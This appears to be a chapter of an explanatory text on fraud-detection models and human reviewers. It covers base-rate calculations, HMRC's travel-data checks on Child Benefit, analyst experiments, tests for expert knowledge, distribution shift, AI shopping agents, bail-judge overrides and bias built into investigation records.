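The estimated probability of fraud has fallen from 25% to about 1%, so the analyst can release the money. The size of the fall depends on the ratio between the 60% of legitimate cases and the 2% of frauds in which the document appears. A document found in only 6% of legitimate cases and 0.2% of frauds would lower the estimate just as far, but it would help fewer customers.

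Asking for the letter also makes some honest customers look worse. Of the 75 genuine customers, 30 have no letter to send. Nearly all of the 25 fraudsters also send nothing, so the probability of fraud for a payment without a letter rises from 25% to 45%. If Ana's brother is still in the ambulance, the bank's request leaves her worse off. The probability of fraud for a payment with a letter would also rise above 2% once fraudsters learned that a letter was enough. If they sent a forged one in 30% of cases, it would be 14%.

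A model could also use such letters if the bank routinely collected them and added "letter received" to the inputs. It would then learn to score those payments at about 1%. What counts as missing context depends on the list of inputs, which can grow, especially if software can request the documents itself. Reviewers keep an advantage where the useful fact is too rare or varied for anyone to have created a field for it, or where the organisation holds the fact but hasn't connected it to the system.

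### Flights out and no record of the return

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, had a problem of this last kind with Child Benefit, which it pays to about 6.9 million families. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, investigated the case in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). Claimants generally have to live in the United Kingdom, but after HMRC accepts a claim for a newborn, it may not hear from the family again until the child is 16. It therefore relied on parents to report when they moved abroad.

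In 2024 HMRC tried to find claimants who had emigrated without reporting it. It sent the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants to the Home Office, the interior ministry, which matched them against airline records and returned the names of people who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. The check used a single threshold, with no trained model or fraud score, so it doesn't show how accurately machine learning would have done the job. But any rule gives the same result for identical inputs, and a mother who emigrated to Spain could have the same flight records as one who flew there and came home by ferry.

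The travel records could be wrong about both departures and returns. Airlines submit passengers' details before travel, so someone who cancelled a trip because of illness could appear to have left. Someone who flew out and returned by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel could appear never to have come back. Residents of Northern Ireland had a particular difficulty, because they could fly out from home, return through Ireland and cross a land border that leaves no travel record. The Home Office had warned HMRC that the data alone couldn't establish where anyone lived.

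In the pilot, experienced compliance staff therefore looked for evidence of continuing British employment in Pay As You Earn, the system through which employers report wages and deduct tax. This took some judgment, because a pension from a former employer can look like a wage, and a director of a British company may live anywhere. The staff removed 12% of the original matches before HMRC contacted anyone. HMRC then opened 3,656 enquiries and found 61% of the claimants ineligible. If everyone the staff removed was eligible, including them in the enquiries would have lowered that share to 54%, so the check raised precision by about seven percentage points. HMRC can't be sure they were all eligible, because it didn't investigate them.

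HMRC dropped this upfront check when it expanded the scheme in August 2025. The experienced staff it had planned to use weren't available in time, and it considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. Employees had agreed the change at a workshop in May, without a formal assessment of the risks. By October HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries, and in each case it suspended payments at once and asked the claimant to prove she lived in Britain.

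HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not automate these decisions, because its staff carried out the suspensions. It could therefore have truthfully promised human involvement throughout the first rollout. But the staff did not have the payroll records in front of them, even though HMRC held those records.

By April 2026 HMRC had confirmed 38% of the matches it investigated in the rollout as ineligible, against 54% in the pilot. Moving the employment check to a later stage should not have changed this share much, because the National Audit Office included people whom the check cleared in both percentages, whether HMRC cleared them before or after stopping their money.

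Several other changes make the two figures hard to compare. The matching covered five years of travel instead of 12 months, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. The longer period made the system more likely to flag a parent for an absence that ended before the child was born. Claimants who had travelled to the European Economic Area, probably the majority, received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions instead of the six-page letter used in the pilot. From the end of October, HMRC also let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, and it attributes the lower percentage to these confirmations. The National Audit Office thinks they probably lowered the standard of evidence, in which case some of the people HMRC cleared were not entitled to the money. Conversely, some of the people whose payments HMRC ended because they didn't reply may have been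 eligible.

A better measure of the missing check's effect is the number of payments HMRC restored when it brought the check back. In October and November, HMRC ran a simplified version on the open cases and automatically reinstated 5,327 payments as a result. The simplified check was more generous to claimants than the original. At the pilot's rate, the original would have spared about 3,000 people a suspension.

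In total, HMRC confirmed 14,156 of the suspended claimants (59%) as eligible or cleared them through the employment check. The National Audit Office's press notice gives the number of eligible claimants as "over 8000", apparently leaving out those cleared by the employment check. HMRC had finished with about three-quarters of the eligible cases by mid-November, but roughly 1,000 were still open at the end of December. It could not say how long families had waited for their money on average. By April it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation.

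The scheme still saved money. HMRC put the gross savings from the first rollout at £60 million. That was less than half the £128 million it had expected for the year, partly because it opened fewer enquiries than planned. Before the rollout, it had projected a return of about £14 for every £1 spent, and the government usually looks for at least £3. On those figures, a slower rollout with experienced staff would probably have paid for itself too.

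HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with 50 new enquiries a week and raised this to 100 in late April. Claimants now have at least a month to answer before HMRC suspends anything, and the employment check comes first again. The Home Office has added ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys to the matching. HMRC removes cases where the child was born after the parent's absence and cases where a Northern Ireland claimant travelled to Ireland. Most of these changes supply the missing context as an input, but the employment check still seems to need a person with some experience. It also can't help the self-employed, who don't appear in payroll records.

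### Analysts who read the same data as the model

The staff in HMRC's pilot consulted a record that the matching rule had not used, but many fraud analysts see much the same data that the model used to compute its score. Amarasinghe and colleagues tested what reviewers add in this situation. The experiment is several years old, but it used real payments from the online merchant's review band and three professional analysts.

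The analysts judged transactions under three conditions. They first saw only the payment details and the customer's history, then also the model's score, and finally the score with an explanation listing the six inputs that had affected the score most. Each condition had 500 transactions, about 15% of them fraudulent.

| What the analysts had | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments refused | Escalated | Seconds per decision | Revenue lost |
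|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51 | 8.9% |
| Data, score and explanation (three methods) | 80.9–83.2% | 38.4–40.5% | 8.0–12.1% | 2.6–3.2% | 58–67 | 9.7–11.6% |
| Data, score and random explanation | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56 | 9.0% |

The last column shows the revenue lost to wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. The researchers assumed a missed fraud costs the merchant three times the value of the payment, and a wrongly refused customer costs 0.8 times the value, which covers the risk of losing the sale and the customer's later business.

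Seeing the score made the analysts faster and more accurate, but the change in lost revenue was not statistically significant. The gain in accuracy came almost entirely from refusing fewer legitimate payments, a mistake that costs less than missing a fraud. The analysts caught about half of the frauds with or without the score.

The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because approving every payment would have been right 85% of the time. It would also have let every fraud through and, by the researchers' own costs, lost about 13% of revenue, assuming that fraudulent and genuine payments were equally large on average. The analysts did better than that, but they hardly used knowledge of their own to correct the model. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model relies on the same signals in the data as the analysts do, which would explain why the score saved time without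 reducing losses.

Explanations slowed the analysts down and did not significantly improve any measure of correctness. Explanations that listed randomly chosen inputs led to similar results. The analysts did report more confidence with the real explanations. They were sure of 27% to 36% of their decisions, compared with 24% when they had only the score. Explanations of this kind describe the model's calculation and give the analyst no new information about the customer.

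Analysts could get new facts only by escalating a case to a senior colleague. The experiment didn't test how well this works. The researchers counted every escalated case as correct, because the analysts had told them that senior reviewers usually get it right, and added ten minutes to the time. Showing analysts the score cut escalations by more than half. This may have been sensible if they no longer needed help with easy cases, but it may also have been automation bias. In another experiment, cited in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), human monitors were less likely to step in on the least accurate recommendations.

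An earlier experiment with the same analysts and merchant had very different results. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) found that seeing the score reduced accuracy from 62% to 51% and the time per decision from 59.5 to 44.6 seconds. Explanations brought accuracy back to between 57% and 60%. The researchers had picked the transactions so that half were fraudulent, and the analysts could only approve or decline, so random guessing would have been about 50% accurate.

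The share of fraud explains part of the difference. With data alone, the analysts in the earlier experiment caught 36% of frauds and wrongly refused 16% of legitimate payments. In a review band with 15% fraud, those rates would give an accuracy of 77%, almost exactly what the later experiment found. The share of fraud doesn't explain why the score hurt in one experiment and helped in the other. Chance could be part of the reason, because Jesus and colleagues had only 200 transactions in each of the first two conditions and the drop in accuracy was only weakly significant. The analysts may also have assumed, as they usually do, that most payments in the review band were genuine, when half of the sample was fraud.

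The later experiment is more realistic, so its result deserves more weight, but all three analysts went through the conditions in the same order and may have improved with practice. Both experiments are best read as evidence about a reviewer with a screen and roughly a minute to spend, rather than an analyst who can telephone Ana.

### Testing for information beyond the inputs

Comparisons of accuracy, such as those Meehl collected, can't show whether an expert knows something that the model doesn't. An expert may hold an important fact and still do worse overall because she handles the other facts badly. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, illustrate this with an outcome *Y* that depends on a recorded fact *X*, an unrecorded fact *U* and some chance variation:

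*Y* = *X* + *U* + noise.

A model can use *X* precisely but doesn't have *U*. An expert who has both, but registers only whether each is high or low, may predict *Y* less accurately than the model. Ignoring her would still be a mistake, because she is the only source of information about *U*.

They then propose a test for such information. They take two patients whose recorded inputs are identical and swap the doctors' decisions about them. If the doctors relied only on the recorded inputs, with some random variation, the swap is equally likely to make the decisions more or less accurate. If swapping usually makes them less accurate, the doctors must have used other information. The test's null hypothesis is that the expert's prediction and the outcome are independent given the inputs.

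The researchers applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or bowel between 2014 and 2018. Hospitals often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for nine facts, including blood pressure and pulse. The score leaves out whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding much worse. Doctors made the correct decision to admit or discharge for 55% of patients. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 would have been correct for 60%. It would have admitted 98% of the patients who needed to be admitted, while the doctors admitted 99%.

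The score was at least as good as the doctors by Meehl's standard, but the swap test found that the doctors had information the score didn't use. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions increased errors in 42 pairs and reduced them in two. The swap made no difference in the other 956 pairs, because the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome. If the doctors had no extra information, a split as uneven as 42 to two would almost never happen by chance.

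This is good evidence that experts can know relevant facts that a model lacks, though only for a model with nine inputs. The test doesn't identify what the doctors knew, and a system with the full medical record might capture some of it. The doctors' decisions may also have influenced the outcomes, since one of the outcomes that justified admission was an urgent procedure in the hospital. The researchers reply that a different specialist usually ordered the procedure, and that they also counted discharged patients who had to come back.

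No two X-rays are identical, so the swap test doesn't work well for images. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, instead group cases that no model of a chosen type can tell apart, and check whether human predictions still follow the outcomes within each group. In one example, people looked at photographs of teams that had tried an escape-room puzzle and guessed which teams had solved it. The model had only 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people in it. It was right 72.2% of the time, and the best group of people 67.3%. Yet among photographs that the model scored similarly, people's guesses still helped to separate the successful teams from the others. The test ruled out only a simple type of decision tree, so a more flexible model might have found some of this signal in the 33 features.

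Their best-known example is less relevant to missing context than it appears. Three radiologists were no better overall than eight computer models at detecting a collapsed lung. But all eight models reported a collapse in nearly 30% of the 500 X-rays, and on those the radiologists did better, clearing between 19% and 48% of the patients who didn't have one. The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they must have read the same images differently, which a better model could learn to do. Five other radiologists also decided the correct answers by majority vote, which may have favoured people who shared their training.

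The same paper proves how much an expert can add within a group of cases that the models can't separate. A simple formula based on the expert's prediction *Ŷ* reduces the average squared error by at least

4 × Cov(*Y*, *Ŷ*)²,

apart from a small term for cases that aren't perfectly indistinguishable. The covariance, Cov, measures how closely the predictions and the outcomes move together. In the group of 100 payments like Ana's, let the analyst predict fraud whenever the customer has no hospital letter. A share of 0.245 of the payments are fraudulent and have no letter. The covariance is that share minus the product of the overall shares of fraud and of missing letters, or 0.245 − 0.25 × 0.545 ≈ 0.109. The formula therefore guarantees an improvement of about 0.047. In fact, the lowest possible penalty falls from 0.1875, the limit for anyone with only the model's inputs, to 0.140. If the analyst's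 predictions had no relation to the outcomes, the covariance would be zero and the formula would simply ignore her.

Neither paper studied fraud analysts. A bank could run the swap test on its own review band by pairing payments with the same fraud score and exchanging the analysts' decisions. It would first need to learn the outcomes of the payments the analysts refused, either by releasing a random sample of them or by checking afterwards which were genuine.

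### When the customer is deceived too

A doctor can usually assume that a patient wants her to find out what is wrong. HMRC had less reason to assume that claimants would cooperate, because someone who has moved to Spain may hide the move. Banks have a different problem, because a scam victim may honestly give wrong answers after being deceived.

If the analyst asks Ana only whether she made the payment herself, the usefulness of her answer depends on the kind of fraud. Of the 100 payments like hers, 25 are fraudulent. If 20 of those involve stolen card details and five involve customers tricked into paying, the 20 cardholders whose details were stolen will say no, while the five deceived customers and the 75 genuine ones will say yes. The chance of fraud after a yes is then five in 80, or about 6%. If instead 20 customers were deceived and five had their card details stolen, a yes lowers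 the chance only from 25% to 20 in 95, or about 21%.

The first mixture is closer to card fraud and the second to fraudulent bank transfers, where most losses come from manipulation of the payer. So a bank that finds phone calls effective for card payments can't assume they will work for transfers.

The hospital letter is also weak evidence if fraudsters think to supply one. A criminal who invents an accident to get money out of Ana can send her a convincing letter to support the story, and she will pass it on to the bank in good faith. If half of the frauds came with such a letter, a payment with one would still have a 22% chance of being fraudulent, hardly less than the original 25%.

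The analyst needs a fact that the fraudster doesn't control. She can ask whether Ana has spoken to her brother on a number she already had, or whether a stranger contacted her and told her to keep it secret. Better still, she can find the clinic's number herself and call it. It is three in the morning in Lisbon but mid-morning in Bangkok, so somebody should answer. If the clinic confirms that it is treating the brother and expects €4,800, the bank can release the payment with some confidence. If nobody answers, the analyst has to decide whether to overrule a customer about her own money. With the second mixture of frauds, refusing everyone who says yes would stop nearly four genuine payments for each scam.

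## Unusual but legitimate transactions

The calculations about Ana's payment have so far assumed that her score of 25% is correct. If the model is calibrated, 25% is correct on average for all payments with that score, but few of them are night-time payments from Lisbon to a clinic in Bangkok. The model has to estimate the risk of her payment from a handful of very similar payments or a larger number of less similar ones.

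Legitimate payments can be unusual in different ways. A payment for an emergency abroad is rare, but other customers have made similar ones. A purchase by an AI agent is a newer kind of behaviour, with few or no precedents in the training data. In the spring of 2020, nearly everyone's behaviour changed at once, a sweeping form of distribution shift in which even ordinary payments stopped resembling past ones.

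### Why odd payments look suspicious

An unusual payment is more likely to be fraudulent than a typical one, because a thief doesn't know the cardholder's habits. Suppose 60% of fraudulent payments are unusual for the customer, compared with 2% of legitimate ones. A million payments with 1,000 frauds among them would include 600 unusual frauds and 19,980 unusual legitimate payments. An unusual payment would be about 29 times as likely to be fraudulent as one picked at random, but 97% of unusual payments would still be legitimate.

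A model trained on accurate labels could learn to score these payments at about 3%, but one trained on data that records refused payments as fraud would score them higher. An anomaly detector has no fraud rate to learn from, so someone at the bank has to decide how unusual a payment must be before it is flagged.

Honest customers often make payments that don't fit the expected pattern. *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini et al., 2025) describes a model that Visa's researchers trained to predict each cardholder's next payment, using a sample of about six billion transactions by 30 million people. In the test month, the model's top prediction was the right merchant 14% of the time and the right country 56% of the time. Fraud is far too rare to account for the misses, so it is normal for a payment to differ from the top prediction, and only a large or peculiar difference could be a sign of theft.

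### How a score hides thin evidence

Suppose the bank's records contain 12 past payments like Ana's, of which three were fraudulent. The estimated fraud rate is 25%, but the 12 payments are compatible with any rate from about 5% to 57%, the 95% confidence interval. If the true rate were 57%, a sample of 12 would contain three or fewer frauds only about one time in forty. If it were a little over 5%, three or more frauds would be equally unlikely. With 300 frauds among 1,200 similar payments, the estimate would also be 25%, but the interval would run only from about 22.5% to 27.5%.

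A bank might release a payment with a 5% risk of fraud without calling anyone and refuse one with a 57% risk outright, but the analyst sees "25%" in both cases. A very low score can also mislead. If none of the 12 payments had been fraudulent, the estimate would be zero, but the true rate could still be as high as 26%.

Most models use close matches as well as payments that resemble Ana's in only some respects. This gives them more data, but it isn't clear which respects matter. Suppose that 30% of large first payments to a new continent are fraudulent, and that 1% of payments to hospitals are. Ana's payment belongs to both groups. Even if each group contains thousands of payments, making both figures precise, the fraud rate for payments with both features could be close to either one.

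A calibration check may not reveal the problem. The model passes if 2,500 of the 10,000 payments scored at 25% turn out to be fraudulent, even if those 10,000 include 100 emergency medical payments made abroad, only five of them fraudulent.

The Brier score, the squared penalty used earlier to compare a model with an inconsistent analyst, separates the two sources of uncertainty. If the model gives a probability *p* to payments whose true fraud rate is *q*, the average penalty is

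*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term, called aleatoric uncertainty, remains even if the bank knows the rate exactly, because payments with the same inputs turn out differently. Only a new input can reduce it. The second term, called epistemic uncertainty, comes from estimating the rate wrongly, and more data can shrink it. If the true rate for payments like Ana's is 5%, a score of 25% has an average penalty of 0.0475 + 0.04. If the true rate is 25%, the same score has an average penalty of 0.1875 + 0.

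In the first case, more records of emergencies abroad, perhaps from other banks, would help the bank. In the second, more records wouldn't help, however many it had, and it needs different information about Ana. In both cases, a call to the clinic could confirm whether her payment is legitimate, but it would add only one record to the existing 12.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection tries to identify inputs that differ too much from the training data for the model's score to be reliable. One method measures the distance from a new payment to the nearest past ones. Another trains several models on different samples of the data and compares their scores. If five models gave Ana's payment scores of 4%, 11%, 25%, 38% and 47%, the average would be 25%, but the wide spread would suggest that the training data include few payments like it.

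Out-of-distribution detection can use the same distance measurement as anomaly detection, but the bank treats a large distance as a reason to doubt the model rather than to suspect the customer. If the bank blocks everything that either method flags, the effect on Ana is the same.

Distance is also hard to define. If large amounts, night-time payments, clinics and Thailand are each common in the bank's data, a system that checks each input separately will find nothing odd about Ana. But if it checks every combination of inputs, nearly every payment is unique. Adding more checks also adds false alarms. Srivastava and Paul (2026) report in *Agentic Commerce Bench* that seven detectors, each set to flag 10% of honest activity, together sent 47% of it to review.

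Comparing several models does not reveal a mistake they all make, and they are likely to share mistakes if they learned from the same incomplete records. None of these methods helps with fraud that looks familiar, such as the small first payments of an investment scam.

### When everyone's spending changed in 2020

In March and April 2020, lockdowns closed shops and grounded flights, and many people who had always shopped in person began ordering online. Banks seldom publish their models' error rates, so it is hard to know how many honest customers had payments blocked that spring. But a calculation shows how a reliable sign of fraud can become unreliable within weeks.

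Suppose that in February, 20% of frauds and 0.1% of legitimate payments are first online orders by customers who have always paid in person. In a million payments with 1,000 frauds, that makes 200 fraudulent orders of this kind and 999 legitimate ones, so about one in six is fraudulent. By April, during a lockdown, such orders make up 3% of legitimate payments. There are still 200 fraudulent ones, but now 29,970 are legitimate, so about one in 150 is fraudulent. A model trained before the lockdown would still give each of these orders a 17% probability of fraud.

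The bank would notice the change quickly, because such payments would be 25 times as common and it can count them without waiting for labels. It would take longer to learn whether customers had changed their habits or criminals had found a new method, because the disputes that could settle this arrive days or weeks later. Until then, the bank would have to choose between stopping thousands of grocery orders and ignoring a sign that used to indicate fraud.

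Retraining on the new data corrects the model's errors on grocery orders but can make it flag payments that were normal before lockdown. A model trained mainly on the lockdown months would have had few examples of payments made abroad, and might have flagged those of the first holidaymakers of 2021 as fraud.

### Purchases by AI agents

An AI shopping agent is software that finds, chooses and pays for products on a customer's instructions. In *Inside agentic commerce*, Mastercard executives Reiskind, McWaters and Vale (2026) warn that agents may buy at odd hours, in distant places or in rapid succession, as fraud bots do, and that banks may decline the purchases. In a press release about its Trusted Agent Protocol, Visa (2025) similarly warns that the software shops use to keep bots off their websites may block agents. Neither company gives a figure for legitimate agent purchases that were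 declined, and each was promoting its own remedy.

*How Fraud Defences Must Evolve to Protect Agentic Commerce*, by FICO, another vendor, explains why purchase speed may stop working as a warning sign. No person can make hundreds of purchases within seconds, so that speed used to point to fraud, but an authorised AI agent can do so legitimately. FICO also states that the data used to train today's models contain no purchases by agents. If that is right, agent purchases are the extreme case of thin evidence, because there are no past payments to count, rather than 12.

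A bank can't safely trust all automated purchases. Visa's *From bot to buyer* reports that malicious transactions by bots rose 25% over six months, and 40% in the United States.

Two experiments have tested whether software can recognise AI agents. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four models to separate human visitors to a website from bots, then tested them on sessions in which an AI agent operated the browser. Three of the models classified between 30% and 39% of these sessions as human and the rest as bots. The fourth classified them all as bots. None could answer correctly because "agent" wasn't among the labels. After the researchers added that label, the models identified every agent. This result may overstate the models' ability to recognise agents, because the human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs and the agents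 were doing other tasks.

Either mistake can hurt an honest customer. If the bank mistakes her agent for a human, it may compare the agent's behaviour with her habits and find it unusual. If the shop takes the agent for a bot, it may block it.

The second experiment suggests that shops block fewer agents than Visa's warning implies. In *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026), seven commercial and open-source agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and wrote in a forum on a test website. Their typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from the students and from one another. But Cloudflare's widely used bot detection caught only one of the seven agents. The experiment didn't test a bank's fraud model, which makes a separate decision when the agent pays.

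Under Visa's protocol, approved agents would identify themselves with a cryptographic signature and tell the shop what they intend to buy. The signature can show which agent is paying, but not whether the agent understood its instructions or whether the seller is honest.

Srivastava and Paul, who work for Gordon AI, studied fraud that can still occur after identity is confirmed. They tested their own fraud detectors on simulated payments based on 1,068 real ones. The detectors flagged 6.5% of honest sessions and did no better than chance on eight of 20 types of fraud. They caught only 3% of cases in which a seller charged 15% to 70% above the quoted price, because honest prices often rose by similar amounts. Catching more would have meant refusing about a fifth of legitimate purchases.

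Accidental double payments were just as hard to separate from fraud. In the simulation, about a fifth of payments failed, agents retried most of them, and 65% of the retries resulted in a double payment. One check flagged nearly all of these accidents and every session in which a seller had deliberately provoked double payments, but it couldn't distinguish between the two.

These results may not carry over to ordinary shopping, because over 80% of the real payments came from a single agent and the median payment was $0.007. A human review would have cost about a dollar, or 143 times the median payment. That is trivial compared with Ana's €4,800, but it rules out human review for most payments of that size. FICO proposes a model that learns each agent's pattern from its past activity. This won't help with an agent's first purchases because, as Srivastava and Paul point out, every new customer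 starts without a history.

A customer whose agent is refused may not complain. PYMNTS's *Agentic Commerce May Force New Focus on False Declines* observes that the customer may never see the checkout page or learn why the purchase failed. The bank would then lose one of the few ways it finds out about a mistake.

### Larger models trained on more payments

More data should help most with rare events of a known kind. A bank with 12 payments like Ana's might find 1,200 in a card network's records. This is one reason to expect better results from payment foundation models, which companies train on very large numbers of transactions and then adapt to tasks such as fraud detection.

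Visa's TREASURE is one of these. Yeh and colleagues at Visa claim that, in tests on past data before full deployment, it improved the detection of abnormal behaviour by 111% over the system Visa was using. They don't disclose the measure, so nobody outside Visa can tell whether the model caught more fraud, wrongly stopped fewer customers, or both. They describe the model's task as predicting whether a payment is part of the user's normal behaviour. Visa may define abnormal behaviour as confirmed fraud, but if it doesn't, a model could improve at this task by flagging more people like Ana.

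The researchers also trained a version of the model for this task alone, and it beat the old system by 96%, so most of the gain didn't depend on training one model for many purposes. The paper gives no separate result for rare cases. Because there are more than 100 million merchants, the model maps infrequent and new ones to shared identifiers, which may make it less accurate on rare cases. A small clinic in Bangkok could share an identifier with unrelated businesses, some of them fraudulent. The data begin in September 2020, after the first lockdowns, so the test can't show how the model would have performed during them.

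*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026), from the payment company Ant International, is more relevant to the problem of new behaviour. It reports that adapting an existing model to a new line of business improved the company's business metric by 34.5% over training the same design from scratch. This is also a company's own claim. The result suggests that patterns learned in one market can partly make up for missing data in another, though an average gain could come entirely from common payments in the new market.

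Larger models don't always perform better. *CADENCE* (2026) describes PRAGMA, a model trained on 24 billion banking events from 26 million users and adapted to several tasks, including fraud detection and predicting whether a subscription payment will recur. Making the model a hundred times larger hardly improved its performance on the subscription task. Yeh and colleagues argue that general foundation models for tabular data suit payments poorly because they ignore the order of the rows, which for a card is the customer's history.

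### The broken leg

A person may do better than any of these models on a rare case if she recognises the fact that makes it an exception. In Meehl's example, a formula gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. The formula has no input for broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the data. Anyone with common sense who learned of the injury would predict that he will stay at home.

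The broken-leg example works because the fact is easy to verify and its effect is almost certain. Confirmation from Ana's clinic would be nearly as good evidence, but someone sounding sincere on the phone would not be.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl replied in 1989 that experts who are free to override a formula see too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber the right ones. They thought experts might gain an advantage by overriding more sparingly, but noted that nobody had studied this properly.

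When a formula is usually right, letting an expert override it can add more errors than it removes. Suppose the formula makes the wrong decision in 10 of 1,000 cases, each time because of some rare fact. An expert recognises nine of these, but also wrongly sees an exception in 5% of the other 990 cases. She corrects nine decisions and gets about 50 others wrong, so errors rise from 10 to about 51. To reduce errors overall, she would have to see false exceptions in fewer than 1% of ordinary cases.

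At the online merchant described earlier, about 85% of the payments in the review band were legitimate, so an analyst who releases one will usually be right even if she has misread the evidence. The danger of imagining an exception is greater when the model is confident of fraud, for instance when a customer persuades an analyst to release a payment scored at 95%. Wrongly releasing one €4,800 payment can also do more harm than briefly delaying several legitimate ones.

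### Judges who overrode the algorithm

American bail courts provide some of the best evidence on how overrides turn out. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of failing to appear in court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing, and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

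A judge may override an algorithm because she is more lenient, not because she expects a different outcome. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If she released 83% of her defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 83% with the lowest scores. As in the New York bail study, selective labels were a problem, because outcomes were known only for defendants who were released. The researchers estimated the missing outcomes from the results of judges who released nearly everyone. This was possible because the court assigned judges almost at random within each shift.

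At the same release rate, the judges' choices led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance. The 90% figure also appears in the version Angelova and colleagues published in 2025.

The good judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar in the data it used, so overriding less often doesn't seem to explain why they did better. They differed in how they handled information that the algorithm didn't use. Judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and the report included some of this information, such as whether a defendant was homeless and a pretrial officer's notes on the case.

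The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little. Refusing Ana because her payment goes to Thailand would be a similar mistake. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence. This led to no detectable fall in misconduct. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker ones put more on demographic facts such as race. The better judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, though the two groups had similar experience on the bench.

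Other research that Angelova and colleagues review mostly supports the same conclusion. Managers who often overrode a hiring test hired worse employees, and most departures from a guideline on treating irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know when an exception is warranted.

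Pressure to follow the algorithm may not improve decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, but defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

The bail study measures all overrides together, not only those in rare cases, so the judges could have been right about the truly rare cases and wrong about the rest. Still, it suggests that a bank should find out which analysts make good exceptions before it allows all of them to make exceptions. That takes a lot of data. The judges averaged about 600 cases each, and the estimates were still too imprecise to identify which individual judges made good exceptions. An analyst who spends five minutes on each alert could review about 19,000 payments a year, enough for a much better estimate if the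 bank learned how those payments turned out.

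## Bias learned from past fraud investigations

If investigators check one group of claimants more often than another, their records will contain more fraud from that group even if both groups cheat equally often, and a model trained on those records will learn the difference. This complicates the case for using human review to protect claimants from a biased model, because people also made the records that biased it.

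### How equal fraud rates become unequal records

Suppose a benefits agency pays 10,000 foreign-born and 10,000 native-born claimants. In both groups, 2% of claims are fraudulent. Investigators check 10% of the foreign-born claimants and 2% of the native-born claimants. They pick people at random within each group and always reach the right conclusion.

| | Foreign-born | Native-born |
|---|---|---|
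| Fraudulent claims | 200 | 200 |
| Claimants investigated | 1,000 | 200 |
| Frauds recorded | 20 | 4 |
| Honest claimants investigated | 980 | 196 |
| Recorded frauds as a share of all claims | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| Recorded frauds as a share of investigations | 2% | 2% |

The agency then trains a model on all 20,000 claims and treats everyone it never investigated as honest. The model learns that fraud is five times as common among foreign-born claimants. In the earlier formula for unrecorded fraud, (1 − *η*) × *p*, the true rate *p* is 2% for everyone, but the unrecorded share *η* is 90% for foreign-born claimants and 98% for native-born ones. A test against the agency's records wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the records contain the same fivefold difference.

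If the agency divides next year's 1,200 investigations in proportion to the scores, it will check 1,000 foreign-born claimants and 200 native-born ones, and again find 20 frauds and four, reproducing the difference. This is a feedback loop, in which a model's output determines the data for its next round of training. The loop is worse if the agency investigates only the claimants with the highest scores. It will then check 1,200 foreign-born claimants and no native-born ones, and find 24 frauds, so the next model will predict no fraud among native-born claimants.

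As the last row of the table suggests, one remedy is to train only on investigated claimants. This works here because the investigators chose claimants at random within each group. Suppose instead that they had checked native-born claimants only after a strong tip and found 20 frauds in 200 checks. The fraud rate among investigated native-born claimants would be 10%, and the model would learn a fivefold difference in the opposite direction.

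Mistaken findings are harder to correct. If investigators wrongly recorded fraud against 3% of the honest foreign-born claimants they checked, perhaps because they mistook a missing document for deceit, they would add 29 false findings to the 20 real ones. The recorded fraud rate would rise to 4.9%, and no choice of training cases would bring it back to 2%.

Random checks across both groups would correct the bias in who gets investigated, but not the mistaken findings. They are also imprecise when fraud is rare. With 600 random investigations in each group, the agency should find about 12 frauds in each, but a gap of eight or more would arise by chance about one year in eight. A result of 8 and 16 could easily be mistaken for proof that one group commits fraud twice as often.

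### Why deleting nationality is not enough

An agency might try to prevent this by removing country of birth from the inputs. The model can still learn the difference through a proxy, an input correlated with the removed one. Suppose 80% of foreign-born claimants and 20% of native-born claimants live in the same district. The records will contain about 17 frauds per 10,000 claimants in that district and seven per 10,000 elsewhere. A model that uses only the district will give foreign-born claimants an average score 1.6 times that of native-born claimants. It will also give the higher score to the 2,000 native-born claimants who live in the district. Adding more proxies, such as rent or family size, could bring the ratio closer to five.

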